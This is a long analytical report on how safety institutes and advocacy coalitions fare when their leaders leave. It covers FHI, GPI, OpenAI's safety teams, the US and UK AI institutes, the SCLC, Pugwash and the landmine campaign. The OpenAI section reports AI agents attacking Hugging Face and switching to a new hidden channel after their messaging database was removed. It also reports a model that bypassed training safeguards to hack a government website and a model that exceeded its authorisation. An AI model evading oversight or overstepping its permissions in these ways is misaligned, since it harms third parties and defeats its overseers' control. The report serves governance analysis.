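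FHI's own conduct made the faculty's work harder. Staff used Gmail when the university required Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once bought a phone card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bills. Each lapse was trivial, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it misjudged several times how others at Oxford would take its messages. His admissions deserve weight because he also criticises the faculty, describing "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and had no motive to excuse it.

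In a personal reflection quoted in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef where odd fish can thrive in small holes, and wrote that FHI "grew too big for its hole". One participant in the discussion repeated gossip that the trouble came largely from hiring many junior people for the governance team and the scholars' programme. Another replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the story, but gave no details. The freeze did, however, come soon after the institute reached its largest size.

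The dispute went unsettled because authority was concentrated in the director, though that probably did not cause it. Bostrom was responsible for relations with the faculty, and by all accounts he spent little time on them. His operations staff worked very long hours to make up for this (Singh sometimes worked 22 hours in a day), but they could not change FHI's policy towards the university. Someone with his authority and a taste for university politics might have found a compromise before 2020. After the freeze, a compromise was much less likely, because a new manager would have faced a faculty that already distrusted the institute.

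### The Global Priorities Institute

The faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. It shared some of FHI's interests, including existential risk and AI. Ough mentions it as a comparable organisation that survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and calls it less zany and easier for academics to understand. Its researchers produced the kind of work that Bowerman said the faculty valued, publishing in philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*. Bureaucracy alone can't explain why FHI closed, though GPI may have had an easier time because it was more conventional.

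Unlike FHI, GPI also changed its director. The founding director, Hilary Greaves, led it for its first few years. Eva Vivalt then took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed her, as Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Vivalt praised and planned to build on the community of philosophers and economists that Greaves had created. Open Philanthropy, which had supported GPI in February 2023, later recommended two further grants worth £2.4 million for its operating costs.

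But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists its workshops, publications and the universities that hired its trainees, but gives no reason for the closure. The institute may have run short of money or leaders, lost the university's support, or decided that it had done enough. GPI is good evidence that the faculty could tolerate such an institute for several years, but until the reason for its closure is known, it only weakly supports the claim that good relations with a host are enough to keep one open. It also shows that an institute can replace its founding director and still close sooner than FHI, which lasted 19 years under its founder.

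### What came out of FHI

In its farewell message, quoted in BioEdge's *Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, FHI claimed that AI companies, governments, nonprofits and specialised research centres now worked on topics once confined to the margins of one philosophy department. The claim broadly fits the organisations and people that came out of FHI.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012 with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its founding executive director. Katja Grace began the project that became AI Impacts, which collects experts' forecasts about AI, with the AI researcher Owain Evans and others at FHI. In 2006 FHI helped to start the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and LessWrong grew out of it. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He later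 led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Evans and two of FHI's research scholars created a test of whether language models answer truthfully. Ough says major developers still use it.

People who study AI risk also commonly use several of the institute's ideas. An "information hazard" is true information that can do harm if it spreads. The "unilateralist's curse" is the problem that, when any member of a group can take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down* reproduces a longer list from the closure statement, including AI alignment, AI governance and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to help others. FHI said only that it was "involved" in these. Sandberg writes that, for many topics, outside associates did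 most of the work of building the field.

These accounts come mainly from FHI and its admirers, who remember successful projects better than failed ones. People also disagree on whether its influence was good. Cherwell reported that Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic, called its work "eugenics on steroids". The list is evidence that FHI's work spread, but not that it made the world safer.

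Nearly all of these organisations and careers began while FHI was still open, and some people left because FHI could not keep them. FHI's work survived the closure because it had already spread. But researchers lost a place where a philosopher, an engineer and a biologist could spend a year on a topic that no funder yet recognised. Sandberg describes FHI's usual practice as growing a neglected topic in its "greenhouse" and then handing it over to others. The topics it had handed over were safe, but newer ones had less time to become established elsewhere. Shortly before it closed, FHI began work on whether AI systems could be sentient. GPI, which had taken up related questions, closed the following year.

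Sandberg quotes a former member who doubts that anyone could rebuild FHI by copying its structure, because it relied on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. But the former member also thinks that much of this culture has spread to networks outside Oxford. A founder may therefore have more lasting influence by leaving behind people trained to choose their own questions than by leaving a detailed research plan.

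### Do newcomers do better after a star has gone?

The study of coauthors described earlier found a lasting fall in what scientists published after an eminent collaborator died. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to the whole field, including people who had never worked with the dead scientist. From nearly 13,000 eminent American life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They defined the narrow fields each had worked in by taking the scientist's own papers and using an algorithm from the medical database PubMed to find others on closely related subjects. They then compared the number of new papers in these fields, before and after the death, with the number in similar fields whose eminent scientist was still alive.

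The star's former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers, while everyone else published about 8 per cent more. Outsiders wrote far more of the papers in these fields, so their increase made up for the decline within about five years. The additional papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. They drew on different earlier research and came mostly from people who had not been active in the field, rather than from the star's established rivals.

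The study suggests that outsiders had avoided challenging the stars. Few stars held direct power over grants or journals when they died, so most had probably not been blocking rivals themselves. Newcomers were less likely to enter a field if the remaining researchers were close-knit or the star's collaborators held influential positions. A leader's followers may therefore keep others out even after the leader has gone.

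None of this shows that closing FHI helped research on existential risk. Bostrom is alive and still publishing, so anyone afraid to contradict him before April 2024 had the same reason afterwards. Progress in AI and new money had also been drawing newcomers to the field for years, so a rise in their numbers after the closure would be hard to attribute to the closure itself. Some newcomers at nearby GPI had already challenged FHI's ideas. In 2010 Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague had published their theory of an "anthropic shadow", a supposed bias in estimates of catastrophic risk that arises because only survivors can make them. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a 2024 GPI working paper, disputed that theory.

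The life scientists' successors could also apply to a large public funder that supported many approaches. In AI safety, a few grantmakers provide most of the money. If they share the departed founder's view of which questions matter, they could discourage newcomers much as a star's close collaborators did. A founder's exit may then bring in fewer new ideas than the medical data suggest.

The study is more useful as a warning about what to measure. A count of papers by FHI's former staff alone could show a steep decline after 2024 while the field as a whole was growing, but counting the whole field could hide the loss of a kind of work that only FHI did.

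### Should FHI have continued?

Sandberg takes some comfort in believing that FHI "did not live past its time". He argues that organisations can lose sight of their mission and use up resources that would do more good elsewhere. Bostrom is harsher, and told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. If he is right, FHI stayed open at Oxford about four years too long.

Suppose that 20 researchers work under a freeze like FHI's, that a quarter of those remaining leave each year, and that the rest lose a third of their time to disputes and paperwork. Over four years they put in about 55 years of work in total and lose about 18 of those. If they had all moved to a new organisation at the start, losing six months each, they would have lost 10. Moving early is then the better choice, unless the old host's name and facilities are worth more than about eight years of one researcher's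 work.

The Oxford name may have been far more valuable to FHI in its early years, when it helped topics that many people found ridiculous get a hearing from academics, journalists and governments. By 2020 existential risk had its own centres, donors and popular books, and a well-known researcher needed the name less. The governance team gave it up and prospered. The staff who stayed had reasons to hope, because university officials change and a new chair might have lifted the freeze. But each year of waiting hurt the institute, and it does not seem to have set a date to stop.

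A founder may be badly placed to decide whether to close an institute. Bostrom had spent 15 years building this one, and the staff had jobs and friendships there. Funders had less at stake personally and could have asked each year whether the same people would do more elsewhere. They would also have needed to fund the move, because otherwise staff would have had good reason to prefer an unhappy institute to none.

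How an organisation closes affects how much of its work others can use afterwards. GPI left its research agendas and publications online and invited readers to sign up for news of any successor. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *UOI Annual Report 2026* (2026) includes the Parfit Memorial Lecture, which GPI used to host, so at least one of GPI's activities has continued at the same university. FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, but its staff still put a statement online when it closed, and Sandberg recorded its history, including its mistakes, for anyone who wants to start a similar institute.

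## What happens to a safety team inside a laboratory or government when its head leaves?

Safety teams in AI companies and government departments depend on a parent organisation, as the Future of Humanity Institute did, but their parent organisations can close them much faster. Oxford closed the institute more than three years after freezing its hiring, whereas a company can dissolve a team in a day.

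Suppose the founder of the invented twelve-person institute had built the same group inside an AI company. If she resigned, salaries would not be immediately at risk, because no foundation would have to renew a grant. But the staff would lose her access to the executives who decide when to release a model and how much computing power each team gets. The company might promote her deputy, or it might move half the staff to research and half to a product team. If it split the group, all twelve would keep their jobs and most of their tests might still run, but nobody would be responsible for adding new tests or objecting to a release when the results are bad.

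A capable successor therefore can't keep such a team going unless the laboratory or government still wants the work done. If it loses interest, the head may resign for that reason, and the resignation is then a result of the team's decline rather than its cause.

### Three OpenAI teams that no longer exist

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams that worked on safety or the company's mission. It reorganised its remaining safety teams in July 2026.

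| Team | Its head | The team | Its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned | Dissolved | Other OpenAI teams took over alignment research; Leike continued similar work at Anthropic |
| AGI Readiness, 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned | Dissolved | Divided among several teams |
| Mission Alignment, 2026 | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist | Dissolved | Members moved to other teams |
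| Safety Systems, 2026 | Johannes Heidecke resigned | Kept, under a joint head of research and safety | Continued under an interim head |

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Leike. They had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and they planned to build an automated researcher to do much of the work.

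That promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, which became a smaller share of OpenAI's supply as that supply grew. If the supply had grown ninefold in two years, a fifth of the original amount would have been about 2 per cent of the new total. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised share. Leike said publicly that month that his team had been struggling to get enough. Superalignment had only its employer's promise, whereas an independent institute can hold a funder to a signed grant agreement.

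Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May 2024, six months after joining the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Leike resigned at almost the same time, and within days OpenAI confirmed that it was dissolving the team and moving its staff to other research groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research but left for Anthropic in August, so OpenAI had to replace its head of alignment for the second time in three months.

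The shortage of computing power suggests that the team was already losing the company's support when its leaders left. Their exit probably hastened its end, but better succession planning would not have given it more computing power. The field of alignment research may have lost little, since Leike soon led similar work at Anthropic. But OpenAI lost both the people and a team it had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power.

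The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Brundage resigned as the team's head in October 2024, saying he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. He added that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready, and that the world wasn't either. OpenAI moved the team's economic research under its new chief economist and divided the rest of its work among other teams. Rosie Campbell, a former team member, resigned the following month, citing Brundage's departure and the team's dissolution.

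Advice on readiness is harder to divide among managers than economic research. An economist can do the same study for a different manager, but someone has to combine separate findings and tell the executives that the company is unprepared. If several managers each inherit part of the work, they may all assume that this is somebody else's job.

A safety team can be disbanded even when its head stays at the company, as happened with OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 under Achiam to help staff and the public understand the company's mission, which made it less of a technical safety team than the others. The newsletter *Platformer* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its handful of members elsewhere, while Achiam stayed as chief futurist. OpenAI called this routine reorganisation. A count of resignations alone would miss this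 kind of ending.

### The merger of July 2026

Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that his work included aligning models, rewarding them in training for following set rules, and testing them for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head.

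PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) places Heidecke's exit within a wider shake-up of OpenAI's leadership. It is unclear whether he left because of the merger or whether his exit gave the company an opportunity to carry it out. Because the team had a parent organisation, it got an acting head at once and its work continued, but there was a lasting change in who the head reports to.

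Mark Chen defended the merger on the ground that safety would play an earlier and more direct part in developing models, according to *OpenAI's Head Of Safety Is Reportedly Leaving As Part Of Company Reorganization* (Chen, 2026) in Engadget. The technical case for this is sound. A model might learn during training that it gets better scores by going beyond the permissions its users have given it. Safety staff who first see the model when it is finished can add filters or ask for a delay, but if they work alongside the researchers, they can change how training rewards the model before the habit becomes established, which takes fewer resources and may work better.

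The objection is that a head of research has deadlines of her own. Suppose Jain wanted three more weeks to test a model that the researchers were eager to release. Glaese would have to weigh that request against her research schedule, and if she refused, the executives above her might never hear of the disagreement. The executives would be more likely to hear both sides if safety and research had separate heads.

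How much independence the safety team lost in the merger depends on how much it had before. Stan writes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, so Heidecke may not have had a fully separate reporting line to the company's leadership. OpenAI also kept a separate head of preparedness, the programme that assesses whether models have become dangerously capable. That post could preserve some independent oversight if its holder can report a bad result to someone above the people who want to release the model.

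Later events only partly test these two readings. The most serious incident of the summer came too early to be evidence for either, because the tests and safeguards involved had been designed under the old arrangement. Wired broke the news of the merger on 10 July, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how the agents had been leaving each other messages in an internal database, and found another way to communicate after researchers removed it.

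News emerged in September that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Involving safety staff earlier should help prevent such incidents during training, but the merger was only weeks old, and changes to training take time to plan.

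At the end of September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is evidence against the strongest form of critics' claim that the merger would silence objections, because people inside OpenAI could still find a serious fault and the company could still act on it.

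It is weaker evidence for Mark Chen's argument. Testers caught the fault late in development, through the kind of check OpenAI already had before the merger. If safety staff had already been shaping the training successfully, there might have been less to catch. By September OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure over its agents' behaviour, and releasing a model with this fault would have been reckless however the company was organised. A harder test would be a fault that outsiders don't know about, in a model that OpenAI needs to release to keep up with a competitor.

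### The US institute loses its directors

The US AI Safety Institute started inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. That June the department renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) describes the new name as reflecting a real shift of emphasis away from safety, alongside a wider effort to loosen federal oversight of AI. Kelly could hardly have prevented that shift by staying.

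The centre then went through two directors in about three months. Collin Burns took the post in April 2026 and lost it within days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the *Washington Post*, officials asked him to resign once the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Many people who can test the newest models learned how at the companies that build them. If having worked at one rules a candidate out, the centre will have few qualified people to choose from.

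Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, succeeded Burns and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but an official said the appointment had been understood as interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, his short term was no sign of a crisis, though it left the department looking for a permanent director while AI companies were reporting alarming incidents.

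Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the centre's acting director and was already assessing candidates for the permanent post. He was still acting director on 8 November, according to an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that in October Trump told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

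Raman may not actually direct the staff. In about April, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly invited Michael Kratsios, who leads White House science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

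This puts the next permanent director in much the same position as a nonprofit leader whose founder still attends every meeting. If the senior staff already take instructions from Kratsios and Cairncross, the director may have trouble setting priorities, and a strong candidate might refuse the job for that reason.

### Tests that continued and reports that stopped

Through all these changes, the centre kept its main function of examining unreleased models, including checking whether they could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that by July 2026 it was also working with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The companies had their own reason to continue, because government scientists can find faults that a company would rather fix before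 release.

A partnership with Scale AI, announced in February 2025, the month Kelly left, lasted too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports its first result, published in October 2026, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran the test on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. The work took 20 months, during which the centre changed its name twice and its head several times. It probably helped that there was a written agreement and that Scale had its own staff and an interest in finishing.

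Less is known about how many staff stayed. The Associated Press mentions departures but gives no number. One senior figure, Paul Christiano, kept a connection as an adviser.

But the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, soon after Fall's resignation, members of Congress began asking why, though nothing public links the two events. The missing reports matter more for the centre's legitimacy than the vacancy does, because the public can't tell whether the centre found a serious problem or whether someone persuaded it to soften its findings. Companies can still use the results they receive in private. The public's question is more pressing now that the centre's staff may report to the White House, because the administration also wants American companies to lead in AI. Supporters of the move argue that closer ties to the president could bring more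 attention and money to the centre, which gets only $10 million a year.

Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law making the centre a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder for a future administration to abolish, but it wouldn't ensure that the administration chose a good director, and the reports might not be published again unless the law required it.

Another bill could move the centre's most important task to the National Security Agency. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the agency before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. Government access is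 currently voluntary under Trump's executive order of June 2026. If the bill passes, government testing would be stricter than ever, but the centre, which was created to do that testing, might have much less to do.

### The British institute outlasts its founder

The UK's AI Safety Institute lost its political founder in July 2024, when Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who had announced it the previous November, lost the general election. The new government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It gave the institute £240 million that year, according to a column in Mint's *AI oversight*, and in October 2026 it promised another £120 million.

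By May 2026 the institute had about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* article carried by the *Indian Express*, reports that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. The institute was still publishing its research, unlike its American counterpart. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and the institute released its findings six days later.

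Both countries changed their governing party within two years of setting up an institute, and both gave it a name without the word "safety". Only Britain's new government also spent heavily on it. That supports the view that the parent's priorities matter more than any one person's departure. But this compares only two cases, and Britain had an extra reason to continue because it has no leading AI developer of its own and the institute gives it a say over models built elsewhere. Sunak was also a sponsor, not the institute's director, so its survival after his defeat shows that it had support in both main parties, but doesn't test how well it copes when the person running it leaves.

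The British institute has money and political support, but it is not secure because it depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. In September 2026 it wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he acknowledged, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If a developer or the White House withdraws access, even a director with a full budget and experienced staff will have no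 new models to test.

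## How did earlier movements and coalitions fare after their leaders left?

A safety team can outlast its head as long as its parent organisation wants the work done. Campaign groups and scientists' coalitions usually have no parent organisation and rely on volunteers, member organisations and donors, any of whom can withdraw their support. Some of these groups carried on after losing a founding leader, while others declined with the founder still in charge. Comparing them helps to separate the effects of a leader's departure from those of a change in politics.

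### Why movement organisations decay

For much of the twentieth century, sociologists expected movement organisations to become cautious as they aged. They combined Weber's account of routinisation with Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy". Michels studied European socialist parties before the First World War and concluded that a few officials end up controlling any large organisation. In this Weber-Michels model, officials replace a movement's inspiring first leaders and come to care most about protecting the organisation and their own posts. They avoid offending powerful people and discourage ordinary members from taking part in decisions.

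In *Social Movement Organizations: Growth, Decay and Change* (1966), Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that this was only one possible outcome. Ash, who later took the surname Garner, took a seminar with Zald in 1963. Garner and Zald (2012), in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*, recall that the article began as her answer to an exam question. The seminar had discussed how internal or external pressure could make an organisation vanish, shrink, grow, split, merge, or become more radical or more democratic.

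Zald and Ash expected three changes when a movement lost a charismatic leader. People who had followed the leader more than the cause would drift away. Deputies whom the leader had kept from quarrelling would form rival factions. The remaining leaders would become more professional and cautious, and radicals who disliked this would leave to start their own groups. The central organisation could therefore become more stable while the movement around it broke up.

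Zald and Ash also described causes of decline unrelated to leaders. An organisation with one specific demand is likely to disband once it wins, whereas one with broad aims can always find more to do. An organisation that neither wins nor clearly fails may become "becalmed", keeping an office and some loyal members although hardly anyone still expects it to succeed. They thought the Weber-Michels model fitted becalmed organisations best.

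They offered these ideas as propositions and did not test them. Sociologists later checked nine of them against two American anti-pornography campaigns and found general support. But in groups that small and new, much also depended on the leaders' outlook and how specific the goal was.

A stalled organisation can still be useful. Verta Taylor (1989) interviewed 57 women who had been active in the American women's rights movement between 1945 and the 1960s, when it was supposedly dead. *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a university reading list, summarises her conclusion that a few centralised, exclusive groups kept the cause going between two periods of mass activism. Those groups would have looked like failures if judged by their membership in 1955.

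### Professional leaders in the pro-choice movement

Founders often give way to paid managers. In a 1988 article, Suzanne Staggenborg examined what difference this makes by studying 13 American organisations that campaigned for legal abortion, six of them national and seven based in Illinois. They ranged from NARAL, a national lobbying group, to small feminist collectives run by volunteers. She used their documents and interviews with their leaders and activists to trace how each had changed since the 1960s.

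Staggenborg distinguished two changes that often happen together. An organisation professionalises when people who make a career of such work take over its leadership, and it formalises when it adopts written rules, defined posts and regular procedures. Either can happen without the other, but in her cases professional managers tended to formalise the organisations they led.

She found that volunteers and unpaid founders usually started the organisations and thought of the new tactics. Professionals made the organisations last, especially after 1973, when the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationally in *Roe v. Wade* and many supporters felt they had won. Informal groups had more trouble surviving such periods because they depended on the energy of a few people. But the formal organisations mostly kept to lobbying, lawsuits and elections, and left disruptive protest to others.

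Formalisation helped with coalition work too. Paid employees can attend meetings during working hours and report back to colleagues the same day, while volunteers with other jobs often can't. Coalitions between formal organisations therefore lasted longer. Coalitions that mixed formal and informal groups had more conflict, partly because volunteers could not keep up with paid staff.

Thirteen organisations from one movement are too few to establish how much difference formalisation made, and the political setting may also have mattered. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* agrees that a more professional and formal NARAL was easier to maintain and better able to lobby and litigate, but adds that attacks by opponents of abortion strengthened the movement. Some donors may have given because they were alarmed, and their money would have paid for the professional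 staff. In that case, formalisation was partly a result of the movement's strength.

The finding on tactics has more support. According to *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012), scholars link the professionalisation of the abortion rights movement to fewer new tactics and strategies, and link innovation to people like the opposing side's lone activists. A campaign that replaces its founder with an experienced manager is therefore likely to become steadier, but may need to find new ideas elsewhere.

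### Three coalitions that changed leaders

The Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Pugwash Conferences and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines all outlasted the leaders who had made them famous, but they differed widely in how much money, unity and influence they lost.

| | SCLC | Pugwash | Landmine campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure beforehand | Churches and local groups affiliated to a centre that Martin Luther King led | Individual scientists, national groups and a small central office | Independent organisations with a steering committee |
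| Departure | King's assassination, 1968 | Bertrand Russell withdrew gradually; Joseph Rotblat stepped down as secretary-general in 1973 | Jody Williams stopped coordinating in 1998 and became a campaign ambassador |
| Successor | Ralph Abernathy, King's choice | Bernard Feld, an American physicist already active in Pugwash | Liz Bernstein, a campaigner who had worked in Cambodia |
| Later funding | A brief surge, then a steep fall | Grants and national groups; often short | Largely governments that supported the treaty |
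| Later unity | Senior staff left, and one founded a rival group | No lasting split | Most members stayed together |
| Later influence | Much weaker nationally | Weaker in the 1970s; Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 | Most countries joined the treaty; several began to leave in 2025 |

### The SCLC after Martin Luther King

Martin Luther King Jr. invited about sixty Black pastors and other leaders to Atlanta in January 1957, after the Montgomery bus boycott succeeded, and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) grew out of that meeting. It had affiliated churches and local groups instead of individual members. King was its president and public face, and his speeches and appeals sent in his name raised much of its money. He also kept the peace among ambitious deputies, including Andrew Young, Hosea Williams, James Bevel and Jesse Jackson.

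King knew that someone might kill him, and in 1965 he had the board name Abernathy as his successor. Abernathy was his closest friend and had helped lead the boycott. When King died in April 1968, Abernathy took over at once. Few nonprofits have a clearer succession plan, and Abernathy's right to the post was hard to dispute.

Ralph Abernathy succeeded Martin Luther King as president of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) in 1968, but he did not inherit King's influence over donors, politicians or King's deputies. That spring he went ahead with King's planned Poor People's Campaign, and thousands of people camped in the centre of Washington to demand jobs and incomes. The police cleared the camp after about six weeks, by which time the campaign had won few of its demands. The SCLC did better in 1969, when it helped striking hospital workers in Charleston reach a settlement.

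Then the deputies began to leave. Young went into electoral politics. Jackson, who ran the SCLC's economic programme from Chicago, clashed with the leadership in 1971 over control of a trade fair. The SCLC suspended him, and he resigned and founded Operation PUSH, taking most of the Chicago group with him. Zald and Ash had predicted factions of this kind two years before King's death. Donors who wanted to honour King could also give to the memorial centre that his widow, Coretta Scott King, had set up in Atlanta.

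By 1973 the SCLC was so short of money that Abernathy offered to resign. The board persuaded him to stay, and he left in 1977 to run for Congress. Joseph Lowery, another founder, then led the organisation for twenty years. King's son Martin Luther King III took over in 1997, a rare modern example of the hereditary succession Weber described. When he left in 2004, Fred Shuttlesworth, another founder, replaced him but served for only about three months. The SCLC still has 57 chapters and about sixty staff, but it never regained the influence it had in the 1960s.

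Historians and sociologists disagree about how much of the decline of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) to blame on Martin Luther King's death. Adam Fairclough's history of the SCLC, *To Redeem the Soul of America* (1987), shows that the organisation was in difficulty well before 1968. Its 1966 campaign against segregated housing in Chicago achieved little, and King's opposition to the Vietnam War cost it allies. In *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982), the sociologist Doug McAdam attributed the decline of the whole civil rights movement to a less favourable political climate and divisions over goals and tactics. By then the movement had also won its clearest demands, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

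Funders' preferences may have mattered too. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) found that wealthy donors and foundations mostly supported moderate, professional organisations. The SCLC was unlikely to attract their support once it turned to mass protest against poverty, whoever led it.

Political conditions can't explain everything, because Jackson built a large following in the same years on the same issues. His success suggests that supporters were available but Abernathy could not keep them. King's death probably explains the split better than it explains the loss of national influence, which had already begun.

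### Pugwash after Russell and Rotblat

Pugwash brings scientists from rival countries together in private to discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers. It grew out of a manifesto that Russell, the British philosopher, and Albert Einstein issued in 1955. Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience, chaired the press conference at which Russell presented the manifesto. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian village, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it.

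Russell gave Pugwash public standing but never ran it day to day. He was 85 when the scientists first met, and he did not attend. He soon put most of his energy into mass protest against nuclear weapons, while Pugwash kept to quiet discussions with people close to governments. He formally chaired its continuing committee until 1967, but other members had been doing the work long before then.

Rotblat was harder to replace. As secretary-general from 1957 to 1973, he organised the meetings, managed relations between the national groups and dealt with Western suspicions that Pugwash served Soviet interests. But other participants had many of the useful contacts. An American physicist could talk to a Soviet colleague about missile defence whether or not Rotblat was in charge, as long as both governments let them travel.

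Rotblat's successor, Feld, was an insider. Rotblat stayed active, chaired the British group for a decade, and returned to international office as president of Pugwash from 1988 to 1997. Because he remained involved, the period before his death in 2005, nearly half a century after Pugwash began, shows little about how it would have managed without him. Pugwash continued after his death, under presidents and secretaries-general from several countries.

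Pugwash was less prominent in the 1970s than in the early 1960s, but Rotblat's departure is a weak explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union had begun regular arms control talks, which Pugwash had helped bring about, so their officials had less need of scientists to carry ideas between them.

Scholars disagree about how much influence Pugwash had at its peak. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, including those at Pugwash, helped to change Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. Sceptics give more weight to the superpowers' interests, and point out that the Soviet authorities decided who could attend. If the sceptics are right, Pugwash had less influence to lose when its leaders changed. The Nobel Committee divided the 1995 Peace Prize equally between Rotblat and Pugwash, more than twenty years after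 he gave up its most demanding post. The prize is good evidence of Pugwash's reputation, but not of what its later meetings achieved.

### The landmine campaign after Jody Williams

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Another of the six, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, had hired Jody Williams to build the coalition, and she coordinated it from the United States. Hundreds of groups joined, and each raised its own money and ran its own national campaign. The coalition had a steering committee but no large headquarters, and coordination was mostly Williams and a few colleagues sending information by fax, telephone and later email.

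In October 1997, the Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize jointly to Williams and the campaign, two months before 122 governments signed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines. The campaign's informal structure proved a weakness, because it had no legal entity and had to create one before it could receive its half of the money. The prize also strained relations between Williams and the veterans' foundation. The campaign had been able to leave questions of money and credit open until there was a large prize to share. Jo Freeman had warned in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, written in the early 1970s, that informal groups still have leaders, and that those leaders are hard to hold to account.

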